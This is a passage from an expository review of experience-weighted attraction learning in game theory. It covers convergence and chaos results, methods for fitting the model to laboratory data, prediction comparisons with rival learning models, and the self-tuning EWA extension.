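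Camerer, Ho and Chong conjectured that EWA players can settle on an action that is not their best reply, provided its payoff exceeds δ times the best foregone payoff. For example, a player with δ = 0.5 might keep choosing an action that pays 3 when another would pay 5. With κ = 0, the attraction of the chosen action settles at 3 and that of the better action at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the player keeps favouring the worse action as long as the other players don't change their actions. With δ above 0.6, the player would switch.

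How long this lasts depends on the other parameters. With a gap of only 0.5, a player with λ = 1 often tries the better action, and each try earns the full 5. If φ = 0.9 and N has settled, two such tries in a row give the better action the higher attraction. With κ = 1 the gap is ten times as large, so the player rarely discovers that the other action is better.

The numbers 3 and 5 are also usual payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players earn 3 each if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) shows that EWA players can still settle on mutual cooperation if δ is low enough, because they give too little weight to what defecting would have earned. Players who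 learn by fictitious play never settle on it. The analysis leaves out strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and which people use in this game.

The closest result to a proof of the conjecture is for games on networks. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, studies people who each choose one of two actions, C or D, to play against all their neighbours. In one of Guo's examples, two neighbours earn 4 each if both choose C and 2 each if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C loses 2 and the one who chose D earns 1. If a player has five neighbours on C and five on D, choosing C earns an average of 1 per neighbour and choosing D earns 1.5, so D is the best reply. But a player with δ = 0.5 and a long memory who is already choosing C will keep choosing it, because 1 is more than half of 1.5.

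Guo proves that when mismatches do not reduce payoffs too much, as here, every strict equilibrium remains a possible resting point for players with long memories or very accurate choices, and lowering δ can only add resting points. When mismatches reduce payoffs a lot, lowering δ can remove equilibria, because δ also shrinks foregone losses. If the best reply has a payoff of −2 and the alternative −3, a player with δ = 0.5 has attractions of −2 and −1.5 and drifts away from the best reply. Subtracting the smallest payoff from every payoff, as Camerer and colleagues do, prevents this.

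In these network games, play converges from almost every starting point, because a player who leans towards an action can only push the neighbours towards it too. Forgetful or inaccurate players all end up favouring the risk-dominant action, the one that does better if the others choose at random. In the example, they end up favouring D even if everyone began by preferring C. Between the extremes, the pattern is less regular. In a six-player network with only two equilibria, making one player much more forgetful than the rest produced a third stable outcome, in which half the network chose each action.

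Guo fixes the experience weight at its long-run value and treats choices as proportions, which removes randomness from the model. But δ can take any value from 0 to 1, so the results cover the intermediate values that researchers usually estimate for people.

### How far apart the two older accounts end up

Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found that choice reinforcement and belief learning are much more alike than economists had thought, even though the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that they lead to very different outcomes. The paper compares choice reinforcement with some experimentation to stochastic fictitious play, in which players respond to their beliefs with some randomness. On average, both follow a version of the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds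 the average, with an added term that keeps every strategy in use. The two rules therefore often have the same long-run behaviour, and any mixed equilibrium that is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play is also locally stable under this form of choice reinforcement. The main difference is that players learn faster under fictitious play.

These results are consistent once the choice rule is taken into account. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces an opponent who always cooperates, and defects once in a hundred rounds. Cooperating earns 297 in total and defecting earns 5. This widens the gap between their cumulative attractions, so under the logit rule the player becomes more likely to cooperate. Under Roth and Erev's rule, an action's probability is its share of total attraction. Defecting had a 1 per cent share and received 1.7 per cent of the new payoffs, so its share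 grows, as it would in the replicator dynamics. Hopkins's result covers only the two older accounts, with δ at 0 or 1, and not the values in between.

Duffy and Hopkins apply both models to market entry games, in which players decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Both models predict that play will converge, and only to some of the game's many equilibria. Play in earlier experiments had not matched any equilibrium, so either people learn in some other way or the experiments ended too soon for play to converge.

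### When two players chase each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. Whenever one player leans towards heads, the other has a reason to change, and then the first does too, so the best replies cycle.

In the earlier version of their paper, Pangallo and colleagues worked out when EWA players settle at the even mix in such games and when they keep circling. They set δ = 1, fixed the experience weight at its long-run value, and assumed that players see many plays before each update. For matching pennies, they found that the even mix is stable if λ is at most √(1 − φ²) ÷ (1 − φ(1 − κ)).

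| φ | Largest stable λ if κ = 1 (payoffs add up) | Largest stable λ if κ = 0 (payoffs average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 4.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 14.1 |

A longer memory makes circling more likely when payoffs add up (the middle column) and less likely when they average (the last column). When payoffs average, a longer memory gives each new payoff less weight, so players react less to the other's latest move. When payoffs add up, each new payoff keeps its full weight, and a player with a long memory can build up a strong preference that takes many rounds to undo. According to the formula, the effect of memory reverses at φ = 1 − κ. Camerer and Ho generally estimated φ at between 0.8 and 1, so a longer memory would make convergence harder for most players with κ above 0.2.

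Pangallo and colleagues call matching pennies a cyclic game. In their other classes of two-action games, play generally settles down. When δ = 1, play converges close to the single equilibrium in games that players can solve by ruling out inferior actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In coordination games, where the players want to match, play converges near one of the two equilibria, and sometimes only the better one can last. For example, if matching on one action pays both players 6, matching on the other pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing, players for whom 1 − φ equals λ always end up near the equilibrium that pays 6. In all these classes, players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs end up choosing almost at random.

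Cyclic games can also produce chaos, in which play follows exact rules but tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-run prediction is impossible. Chaos is more common when payoffs are large and one action is better than the other on average. In simulations where players updated after every play, the same broad patterns appeared with more noise, and lowering δ added further noise. From these results, Pangallo and colleagues predict that people's choices will be correlated from one round to the next if they are circling but not if they have settled on a random mix, which experimenters can test.

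### Games with many actions

Galla and Farmer asked what usually happens in complicated games. They generated random payoffs for two players with 50 actions each and let both learn by EWA with δ = 1, κ = 1, a fixed experience weight and payoffs averaged over many plays. They varied how far the players' interests conflicted, from zero-sum games to games in which the two players' payoffs were unrelated.

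Play tended to converge when players' interests were directly opposed and memories were short, and to cycle or become chaotic when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. For a given degree of conflict, the outcome in very large games depends only on the ratio of 1 − φ to λ, and low ratios lead to instability. When play was chaotic, a player might almost never use an action for a long time and then suddenly use it often. Payoffs had quiet periods interrupted by bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

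This chaos can involve many dimensions at once, which makes it very hard to forecast an opponent from past play. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are therefore unlearnable by any method. In a two-action game, by contrast, the cycles are simple enough for an attentive player to notice and exploit.

They also suggest that people may operate in or near the chaotic region, since pooled estimates from experiments give a ratio of about 0.03. This is weak evidence, partly because, as they point out, the estimates come from games with only a few actions. The ratio also depends on the units of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. Their assumption that κ = 1 also favours instability. The estimates they cite for κ run from 0.15 to 0.99. With φ = 0.9, a player at the bottom of that range responds to new payoffs less than a quarter as strongly as the simplified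 rule assumes. The estimates for δ run from 0 to 0.94, all below the value of 1 that they assume.

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* offers a simpler way to predict which games will fail to settle. The method traces the best replies through the payoff table, where they lead either to an equilibrium or into a loop, as in matching pennies. The predicted failure rate is the number of actions per player that lie on loops, divided by the sum of that number and the number of equilibria where the best replies can stop. For a game with one loop of two actions per player and one such equilibrium, the predicted rate is two-thirds.

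*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* tested this score on 1,000 random games with 20 actions each, running six learning rules from 100 starting points per game. For every rule, including a version of EWA that updated after each single play, the score accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often play failed to converge. Both main EWA simulations used δ = 1, κ = 1 and φ = 0.82. The score is less reliable for individual games, since play sometimes failed to converge even in games without loops.

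Loops are also very common among random games. With 10 actions per player and strongly opposed interests (a correlation of −0.7 between the payoffs), 97.3 per cent of games have at least one loop. With 30 actions and unrelated payoffs, 84 per cent do. If real games resemble random ones, this suggests that equilibrium is a poor guide to complicated, competitive situations. But real games may be different. For example, people design auctions and markets, and may do so in ways that avoid loops. Ecology has a similar puzzle. In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time, and ecologists are still working out why.

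### From random choices to averages

Most of these results replace players' random choices with averages, which makes the mathematics manageable but needs justifying. *Mutation-bias learning*, by Bauer, West and colleagues, addresses that step for artificial agents that learn alongside one another. It proves that a deterministic equation, the replicator dynamics with an added mutation term, can approximate the random path of a simple learning rule. That rule is not EWA, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the EWA studies would need a proof of this kind to replace their checks by simulation.

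### Identical traders with different habits

*Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using Experience Weighted Attraction Learning* (Nicole and Sollich, 2017) examines how individuals behave when a whole population learns. In its model, thousands of traders repeatedly choose between two markets, one whose prices favour buyers and one whose prices favour sellers. One group of traders mostly buys and the other mostly sells. A trader learns only what happened in the market they chose.

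Unlike Camerer and Ho's rule, the rule Nicole and Sollich call EWA leaves out foregone payoffs and lets the attraction of the market a trader did not choose fade at a separate, adjustable rate. The rule becomes averaged choice reinforcement if that rate equals the rate for the chosen market, and stateless Q-learning if the unchosen market's attraction does not fade.

The rate at which attractions fade helps determine whether identical traders end up behaving alike. When it is very low, all the traders in a group visit the first market with the same probability. When it is higher and choices follow attractions closely enough, the group splits into traders who nearly always choose one market and traders who nearly always choose the other. The attraction of a market fades while a trader stays away from it, so the trader becomes less likely to return. In an earlier simulation of the same model,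 with 20,000 traders and 50,000 rounds, this split appeared once λ, which sets how closely choices follow attractions, passed a threshold.

The split hardly changes the market totals. In the main example, equilibrium requires about 42 per cent of one group to use the first market, and the theory predicts a figure close to that whether or not the group has split. At that share, both markets give the group the same average payoff, so traders lose nothing by staying loyal to one. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell whether traders were switching between markets or staying loyal to one.

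The theory also predicts an intermediate state in which some traders are loyal and others keep switching. The simulations only partly confirmed this. They produced three clusters of traders instead of two, and eventually the whole group split into loyal camps. The theory assumes an unlimited number of traders with extremely long memories, while the simulations used a finite number with shorter memories. The learning rule also gives no weight to foregone payoffs, although Camerer and Ho's estimates of that weight, δ, are generally around 0.5. Leaving foregone payoffs out is reasonable here because a trader who goes to one market sees nothing of what happened in the other.

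## How well EWA fits and predicts choices in laboratory games

Theorists who simulate EWA players choose the values of δ, φ, κ and λ themselves. To find out which values describe real people, researchers fit the model to choices people made in experiments. They then compare it with rival models on the same choices.

### How to fit a learning model

For any set of parameter values, EWA gives a probability for every action in every round, based on what the player had seen up to then. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions the player actually chose gives the likelihood of the observed choices. Over hundreds of rounds this product becomes too small to handle, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the log-likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameter values that maximize this sum.

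The player in the earlier worked example chose X and then Y. Suppose the player goes back to X in the third round.

| δ | Probability of X in round 1 | Probability of Y in round 2 | Probability of X in round 3 | Likelihood | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −2.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.14 | −1.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −1.65 |

Of these three values, δ = 1 makes the choices most probable, mainly because the player abandoned X right after a round in which Y would have paid twice as much. Tossing a coin for each choice would give a log-likelihood of −2.08, so the model with δ = 0 does worse than guessing. Three choices are far too few to draw conclusions from. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of choices and fit all the parameters together, often assuming that all participants share the same values.

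The starting attractions also need values. A researcher can estimate them with the other parameters, which adds six parameters in the nine-player game (the logit rule depends only on differences, so one of the seven attractions can be fixed arbitrarily). The researcher can also calculate them from first-round choices. If 66 per cent of players start with one of two actions and λ is 0.7, that action's attraction must start 0.95 higher than the other's. Or the researcher can set the values by hand. The method affects comparisons between models, because free starting values can reproduce the first-round choices exactly without any learning, and belief learning restricts those values.

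EWA always fits the estimation data at least as well as the older rules it contains, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for its extra parameters. For each parameter, the Akaike criterion subtracts one point from the log-likelihood, and the Bayesian criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of choices. For one group's 90 choices in the nine-player game, the Bayesian penalty is 2.25 points per parameter. An extra parameter then improves the Bayesian score if it raises the typical probability the model gives to the observed choices from, say, 0.40 to more than 0.41.

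Hold-out prediction needs no such penalty, since a model that has fitted the noise in one part of the data will do badly on the rest. The test's difficulty depends on what the researcher holds out. Predicting the same people's choices in later rounds is easier than predicting other people's choices, and predicting other people's choices in a new game is harder still.

Results also depend on whether the model predicts one choice at a time or a whole game. In one-step prediction, the researcher gives the model the actual history through round 5, for example, and uses it to predict round 6, so an error in one round doesn't carry over to the next. In simulation, artificial players respond to each other's artificial choices throughout the game, and errors can build up. Erev and the economist Ernan Haruvy showed in 2005 that the two methods can produce very different parameter estimates. This seems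 to happen with the weight on foregone payoffs. Some researchers who simulated whole sequences concluded that foregone payoffs count as much as received ones, whereas estimates from predicting the next choice are usually lower.

### The three games of 1999

Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to three sets of existing experiments. The first, by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Barry Sopher, used constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Players had four actions each in one version and six in the other, and played for 40 rounds. The second was the nine-player median game, played for ten rounds. The third was a number-guessing contest. Each player picks a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average (0.7, for example) wins a prize. If everyone expects everyone else to reason this through, they all choose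 0. Real players start much higher and choose lower numbers over the rounds.

The guessing contest is difficult for choice reinforcement to explain because six players in a group of seven usually win nothing, so they can't learn from their own payoffs which number to choose next. But all of them can see the average and work out which number would have won. The constant-sum games are difficult for every learning model to explain because, against an opponent who randomises well, all the sensible actions pay about the same, so players have little to learn.

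Camerer and Ho generally estimated δ at about 0.5 and φ at between 0.8 and 1. People therefore gave a payoff they had missed about half the weight of one they had received, and forgot slowly. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0, which means people add payoffs up, to φ, which means they average them, so the three games did not consistently show which people do.

EWA generally outperformed the two older models, but belief learning did better in some constant-sum games. One would expect a model with more parameters to struggle there, because if the payoffs of the actions hardly differ, the extra parameters mostly fit noise.

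In the working-paper version, Camerer and Ho reported that choice reinforcement often fitted the estimation data better than belief learning but predicted the held-out data worse. Comparing the two models on fit alone would therefore often have favoured the one that predicted worse. Free starting values may be the reason, since they help a model match the choices it was estimated on but not the learning that comes afterwards.

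*Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1998) tested some of the assumptions behind these estimates on the median game and a weak-link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number anybody chooses. The logit rule usually fitted better than a power rule, which bases the odds on ratios of attractions instead of differences, and never fitted worse. Allowing two groups of players with different parameters revealed real differences between people. Letting the parameters drift over the rounds made little difference, because they changed only very slightly.

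EWA also did reasonably well in games that don't fit in a simple table. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* (2000) covers games where one player knows something and sends a signal, and the other responds to it. The economists Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt had proposed how players might form beliefs in such games. Their account correctly predicted which way players would switch, but not how fast. EWA predicted the speed better, and it also forecast better than choice reinforcement. A sender never finds out what a different signal would have earned, so the modeller had to supply these foregone payoffs, and some ways of doing so improved the predictions further.

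### Thirty-one data sets

In 2002 Camerer, Ho and Chong surveyed results from 31 data sets. The most informative comparisons are for hold-out prediction, where EWA predicted better than choice reinforcement in all 11 cases, though usually by a modest margin, and better than belief learning in nine.

In the estimation sample, EWA did better than belief learning in all 20 cases and better than choice reinforcement in 16. A model's raw fit can't be worse than that of a special case of itself, so the four exceptions must come either from a penalty for EWA's extra parameters or from reinforcement models that aren't special cases of EWA.

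This is a good record for a model of individual choices, and the hold-out results make it hard to explain by overfitting alone. But the evidence mostly concerns whether a blend of two models predicts better than either one alone, and it would be surprising if people matched one of the two exactly. A better test would compare EWA with models based on other ideas and have researchers other than its inventors do the fitting.

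### Good at the next choice, poor at the whole game

Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, ran one of the largest tests of this kind, using data from 864 students in Bonn who each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Each player had two actions, and each game had a single equilibrium, in which both players randomised. A computer drew new opponents every round from within a group of eight.

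The test used self-tuning EWA, a later version of the 1999 model that leaves only λ to estimate. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, by Ho, Camerer and Chong, fixes some of the other parameters and replaces the rest with functions of the player's experience. The test compared this model with a basic form of choice reinforcement and two models that Chmura and colleagues introduced. In action-sampling learning, which is related to fictitious play, the player draws a few of the opponents' past actions at random and responds to those. In impulse-matching learning, the player gets a push after every round towards whichever action would have paid more, in proportion to the difference in payoff, with losses counted double. The player then chooses each action in proportion to its accumulated pushes.

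Chmura and colleagues first predicted each person's next choice from that person's real history. They scored a certain and correct prediction as 1, a certain and wrong one as −1, and a coin toss as 0.5. Self-tuning EWA came first with an average of 0.637, only slightly better than guessing and about what a forecaster would score by always giving the chosen action a 57 per cent probability. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching beat a benchmark without learning, which used the overall frequency of each action in the experiment. Self-tuning EWA also best described 47 per cent of the individual players, against 23 per cent for impulse matching.

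Next they had groups of eight artificial players, all following the same rule, play each game 500 times, and compared the average choices with those of the real groups. The order of the rules changed completely, with impulse matching first, action sampling second, and self-tuning EWA and choice reinforcement far behind and almost level. The error of self-tuning EWA was 18 times that of impulse matching. In one game, real players in the row role chose "up" 8 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for impulse-matching players and 50 per cent for self-tuning EWA players. The self-tuning EWA players in the row role stayed close to 50 per cent in all twelve games.

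Chmura and colleagues suggest that this happens because the artificial players learn from one another. When they all start by choosing at random, each adapts to an unrealistic history and creates another for the rest. In the one-step test, the real players' history keeps correcting the model. Estimating λ separately for each game reduced the error only from 0.0805 to 0.0786.

Self-tuning EWA is a good choice from this group for predicting a person's next choice from their record, but not for forecasting a game that nobody has played yet. The result also bears on the long-run studies of EWA, which rely on simulated players learning from each other. A good one-step fit to human choices gives little assurance about such simulations, although those studies used different versions of the rule from the one Chmura and colleagues tested.

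### The market-entry competition

In the most open test, a competition described in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, Erev, Ert and Roth (2010) drew 40 games at random from a large family and had 120 people at Harvard play ten each, for 50 rounds per game. They published the results and invited other researchers to predict the results of a second set of games from the same family, played by new people. Entrants couldn't adjust their models' parameters after seeing those results.

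In each game, four players decide separately whether to enter a market or stay out. An entrant earns 10 points, minus a fixed amount for every player who enters, plus the result of a gamble that averages about zero. A player who stays out gets the result of a smaller gamble that also averages zero. The experimenters did not tell players the payoff formula, but after every round each player saw their own payoff and the payoff the other choice would have earned. EWA can therefore use the actual foregone payoffs here, without substitutes.

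Erev and colleagues scored the models on six statistics, which were how often players entered, how much they earned and how often they switched, each measured separately for the first and last 25 rounds. They divided each squared error by an estimate of the noise in the data, so a score near 1 means a model's error is about as large as chance alone would produce. Before the contest they published nine baseline models for entrants to learn from, including a slightly simplified version of EWA. The scores below come from Erev and colleagues' correction (2010), which revised the original table after a reader found an error.

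| Baseline model | Error |
|---|---|
| I-SAW (small samples, habit and surprise) | 1.38 |
| SAW (small samples) | 3.31 |
| Fictitious play, adjusted for variable payoffs | 4.19 |
| Q-learning, adjusted for variable payoffs | 6.24 |
| EWA | 6.62 |
| Fictitious play with a logit rule | 7.66 |
| Q-learning | 11.72 |
| Equilibrium with identical, randomising players | 24.26 |
| Equilibrium in which players never switch | 33.38 |

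EWA came fifth of nine models. It beat the plain versions of fictitious play and reinforcement learning (Erev and colleagues' name for the Q-learning rule), much as in Camerer and Ho's comparisons, though these versions are not exact special cases of EWA. It lost to both models that adjust for variable payoffs, even though they have two fitted parameters each and EWA has four. Those models lower λ when payoffs vary widely, which makes choices more random. EWA used a single λ of 0.7 for all the games, although the gambles in them ranged from a few points to 90. In these games, adjusting λ to the noise improved fictitious play more than blending in received payoffs did. A modeller could make the same adjustment to EWA.

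Erev and colleagues did not enter their baselines in the contest, so EWA's 6.62 measures how well it fits the first 40 games, not how well it predicts the second set. Teams were free to submit versions of EWA. According to the organisers' announcement, *Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010), 22 teams submitted 25 models, and neither of the top two was an EWA model. The winners, from National Taiwan University, modified I-SAW by limiting the players' detailed memory to the last six rounds. *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* reports that their model's error on the new games was 1.02, compared with 1.17 for I-SAW itself. The runners-up, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a model in which players recall similar past experiences. *Market Entry Prediction Competition 2010* describes three further entries, all of them based on I-SAW.

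The organisers concluded that models in which people rely on a few remembered experiences have a large advantage over models that keep a running average of past payoffs, such as fictitious play. Two of the first 40 games illustrate why. In both, entering earns about 2 points on average even if all four players enter, so everyone should always enter. In one, the gamble pays 70 points with a 4 per cent chance and otherwise loses 3, so when all four enter, each loses a point in 96 rounds out of 100. In the other, the gamble pays 1 point 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 20, so an entrant usually gains 3. Over the last 25 rounds, people entered 80 per cent of the time in the first game and 91 per cent in the second. A player who keeps a long running average will see entering as worth about 2 points in both games, but one who recalls three random rounds will miss the 70-point payoff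 88 per cent of the time and conclude that entering loses points.

EWA with a low φ also has a short memory, but that memory always covers the latest rounds. In EWA, a jackpot sharply raises every player's attraction to entering, and the increase takes many rounds to fade. A player who samples from memory might not recall the jackpot even in the next round.

### Foregone payoffs and habit

The best-fitting EWA in the competition had δ = 0.5, φ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, so κ = 0.5. The values of δ and φ match the 1999 estimates. Other evidence from the same experiment suggests that players paid at least as much attention to foregone payoffs as to the ones they received. The correlation between the latest payoff and the decision to repeat a choice was tiny in both cases, at 0.06 for the foregone payoff and 0.05 for the received one. Erev and Haruvy (2008), in *Learning and the Economics of Small Decisions*,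 list overreaction to attractive foregone payoffs as one of four robust ways people depart from maximising their earnings. The original EWA applies the same δ to all foregone payoffs, while the self-tuning version gives weight only to those at least as good as the payoff received.

Habit complicates the interpretation of δ. In the market-entry games, players picked the option that had just done best 67 per cent of the time but repeated their own last choice 75 per cent of the time. Players in the Bonn experiments repeated their last choice 74 per cent of the time. EWA has no separate term for habit, but when payoffs are positive, a δ below 1 has a similar effect because the chosen action gets its full payoff and the others only part of theirs. Some of what looks like partial attention to foregone payoffs may therefore be a tendency to repeat the last choice.

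### Does the scatter in the estimates count against EWA?

Camerer, Ho and Chong plotted estimates from 20 games inside the cube of learning rules. The estimates did not cluster near any of the corners or edges that represent older models.

In the model's favour, if people followed one of the older rules with some noise, the estimates should lie close to that rule's edge. Spread-out estimates would be expected if neither account is right and people learn differently in different games, which makes sense because fast forgetting, for example, suits some games better than others.

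One objection to EWA is that if its parameters change from game to game, it can describe each game afterwards without predicting the next one. To forecast choices in a new game, a researcher needs to know in advance which parameter values will apply. Some of the variation in estimates across games may also have nothing to do with learning. The estimate of δ depends on where a study places zero on its payoff scale, and estimates from short experiments can be far from the true values even if the model is right.

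The scatter would support EWA if observable features of a game predicted its position in the cube. Self-tuning EWA attempts this by calculating φ and δ from the player's experience. It passed the one-step test in Bonn, with a single λ for all twelve games, but failed the simulation test. In the market-entry games, EWA with one set of values for all 40 games had almost five times the error of I-SAW, which also used one set of values throughout. The scatter is therefore a reason to doubt that everyone learns by fictitious play or by choice reinforcement, but it doesn't establish that the right model lies between them.

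## Extensions: self-adjusting parameters, individual differences and foresight

EWA has three faults. It has too many free parameters, and their best values differ from game to game. Researchers usually estimate one set of values for all players, although people differ. EWA players respond only to the past, so they never consider that their opponents are learning too. Camerer, Ho and their co-authors developed an extension to address each fault.

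### Replacing parameters with formulas

Self-tuning EWA keeps the original attraction equation. Ho and colleagues fix κ at 0 and N(0) at 1 and calculate φ and δ from what the player has seen, so that only λ has to be estimated.

φ depends on how much the opponent's latest choice differs from the opponent's record. Let hₖ(t) be the share of rounds so far, including the latest, in which the opponent played action k. Let rₖ(t) be 1 if the opponent has just played k and 0 otherwise. Then

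- Surprise: S(t) = Σₖ ( hₖ(t) − rₖ(t) )²
- Share of old attractions kept: φ(t) = 1 − S(t) ÷ 2

In the nine-player game, suppose a player treats the announced median as the opponents' choice and has seen 4, 4, 4 and 5. The median was 4 in three-quarters of the rounds and 5 in one-quarter, so the surprise is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 and φ is 0.44. Another 4 would have given no surprise and a φ of 1. The drop is larger after a longer steady run. Camerer and colleagues calculate that φ falls to 0.75 if an opponent switches in the second round, but to 0.19 if the switch comes after nine identical choices. They compare the formula to a smoke alarm, which has to detect real changes without reacting to noise.

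If the formula compared an opponent's record with only the last round, an opponent who randomises would seem surprising in every round. In matching pennies, any choice by someone who has played heads and tails equally often produces a surprise of 0.5. In games whose only equilibrium involves randomising, the formula therefore compares the record with the last W rounds, where W is the number of actions that equilibrium uses. In matching pennies W is 2, so for this player a head followed by a tail causes no surprise, while two heads in a row lower φ to 0.75.

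The 2007 formula for δ compares payoffs:

- δⱼ(t) = 1 if action j would have earned at least as much as the player received in round t, and 0 otherwise

A player who chose 7 when the median was 4 received 55 cents. Every other number would have paid at least as much, so all of them get full weight and the player updates like a belief learner. A player who chose 4 received the highest payoff, so the other numbers get no weight and the player updates by choice reinforcement. A player who chose 3 and received 95 cents gives full weight to 4 and 5 and none to 1, 2, 6 and 7.

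Under this rule, a player moves from something like weighted fictitious play to averaged choice reinforcement as play approaches equilibrium. The earlier version that Camerer and colleagues describe sets δ to φ ÷ W and calculates κ from how unevenly the player has spread their choices, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. In a game with an equilibrium that doesn't involve randomising, φ and δ both approach 1 once opponents become predictable, so if κ is 0 the player ends up using fictitious play. Learning therefore ends in opposite ways under the two versions. It may be hard to tell from players' choices which version is right, because a player who has settled on the best action will keep choosing it under either rule.

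Describing self-tuning EWA as having only one parameter is also generous, because its designers had to choose the factor of one half, the window W and the payoff threshold, even though researchers don't estimate them. Camerer and colleagues say that dividing by W pushes δ towards zero in games with randomised equilibria, which matches estimates from many earlier experiments. The formulas therefore already reflect some of the findings from those experiments.

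### The test on seven games

Camerer and colleagues tested the earlier version on seven games. Five were the median game, the number-guessing contest, constant-sum games, a patent race, and a game in which players choose between two markets of different sizes. The other two were new to this literature. In the price-matching game, two players each name a price from 80 to 200 and both earn the lower one, but the player who named it also collects a bonus from the other. In the "continental divide" game, groups of seven choose numbers from 1 to 14 and can settle at 3 or at 12, which pays nearly twice as much. All five groups whose first median was below 7 drifted to the lower equilibrium, and all five that started above 7 reached the higher one.

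For each game, Camerer and colleagues estimated the parameters on 70 per cent of the players and predicted the choices of the other 30 per cent, 4,674 choices in all. They then repeated this with one set of parameters for all seven games, letting only λ vary. The table sums the hold-out log-likelihoods over the seven games. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Estimated parameters | Separate values for each game | Shared values, except λ |
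|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning EWA | 1 | −6,853 | −6,852 |
| EWA | 5 | −6,730 | −7,100 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 2 | −7,331 | −7,935 |
| Choice reinforcement, adjusted for variable payoffs | 2 | −7,412 | −9,128 |

If a researcher already has data from a game, the original EWA predicts new players of that game slightly better than self-tuning EWA, by 123 points. If the same parameter values must be used for every game, self-tuning EWA predicts better by 248 points, or about 5 per cent more probability on a typical choice. That gain is modest, but the second case is the one a researcher faces with an unfamiliar game. The test still let λ differ between games, so it wasn't quite a test of predicting a game that nobody has played.

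In the continental divide game, belief learning predicted the actual choice 25 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for both versions of EWA, because it misses a difference between the equilibria at 3 and 12. Being one number away from the group costs 2 cents at either equilibrium, so a logit belief learner should be equally precise at both, but real players clustered more tightly at 12. A δ below 1 produces this pattern. With δ = 0.5, a player at 12 compares the 112 cents received with half of the forgone 110, a gap of 57, while a player at 3 compares 60 with half of 58, a gap of 31. The larger gap keeps players at 12 closer to their number.

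Some readers suspected that Camerer, Ho and Chong had tried many formulas and kept those that suited these seven games. So in 2001 they announced at conferences that they would analyse any data sent to them by the end of the year. They received three samples and first analysed one from a guessing contest run by Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter. On its 80 hold-out choices, the original EWA and belief learning tied for first at −279, followed by self-tuning EWA at −309 and choice reinforcement at −344. This is a weak check, because the seven games already included a guessing contest. *Functional EWA* added three more games and found that one of the two EWA models generally predicted best, though one kind of choice reinforcement did well in games where the equilibrium involves randomising.

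The 2007 paper reaches similar conclusions with the payoff-comparison rule. Self-tuning EWA predicts behaviour in new games as well as the original model does. It also fits reliably better than quantal response equilibrium, in which players make logit errors but correctly anticipate the probabilities of one another's choices. In the Bonn experiments, which are a more independent test, self-tuning EWA predicted the next choice well but simulated whole games badly.

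### What the advice would have been worth

Log-likelihoods give little idea of whether a difference between models matters. Camerer and Ho therefore proposed measuring a model's economic value, meaning how much more people would have earned by following its advice. In each round, the researcher uses the model and a player's experience so far to forecast what the others will do next, finds the action with the highest expected payoff, and compares what that action would have earned with what the player earned. For each game, Camerer and colleagues used parameters estimated on the other six.

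| Game | Belief learning | Choice reinforcement | EWA | Self-tuning EWA | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide | 4.6% | −9.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% | −30.4% |
| Median game | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | −1.0% |
| Guessing contest | 26.7% | −7.2% | 40.8% | 49.9% | −63.5% |
| Price matching | 9.4% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| Constant-sum games | 1.1% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 7.5% | −1.8% |
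| Patent race | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Two markets | −1.3% | −1.9% | −1.1% | −2.7% | 9.9% |

Some of the gains are small because even perfect forecasts would hardly have raised earnings. The large gain of half in the guessing contest is modest in absolute terms, since a player in a group of seven would win about one round in five instead of the average one in seven. Only one player per group could count on this gain, because players following the same advice would all choose the same number. In the two-market game, players would have lost money by following any of the learning models.

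The calculation behind the table treats the other players' later choices as fixed, but following the advice might have changed those choices. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong correct for this effect and still find that self-tuning EWA adds the most value.

### Estimating one player at a time

If half the players in an experiment had a δ of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, a single estimate for everyone might be near 0.5, which would not describe any of them. Pooling players who differ can also bias the estimates.

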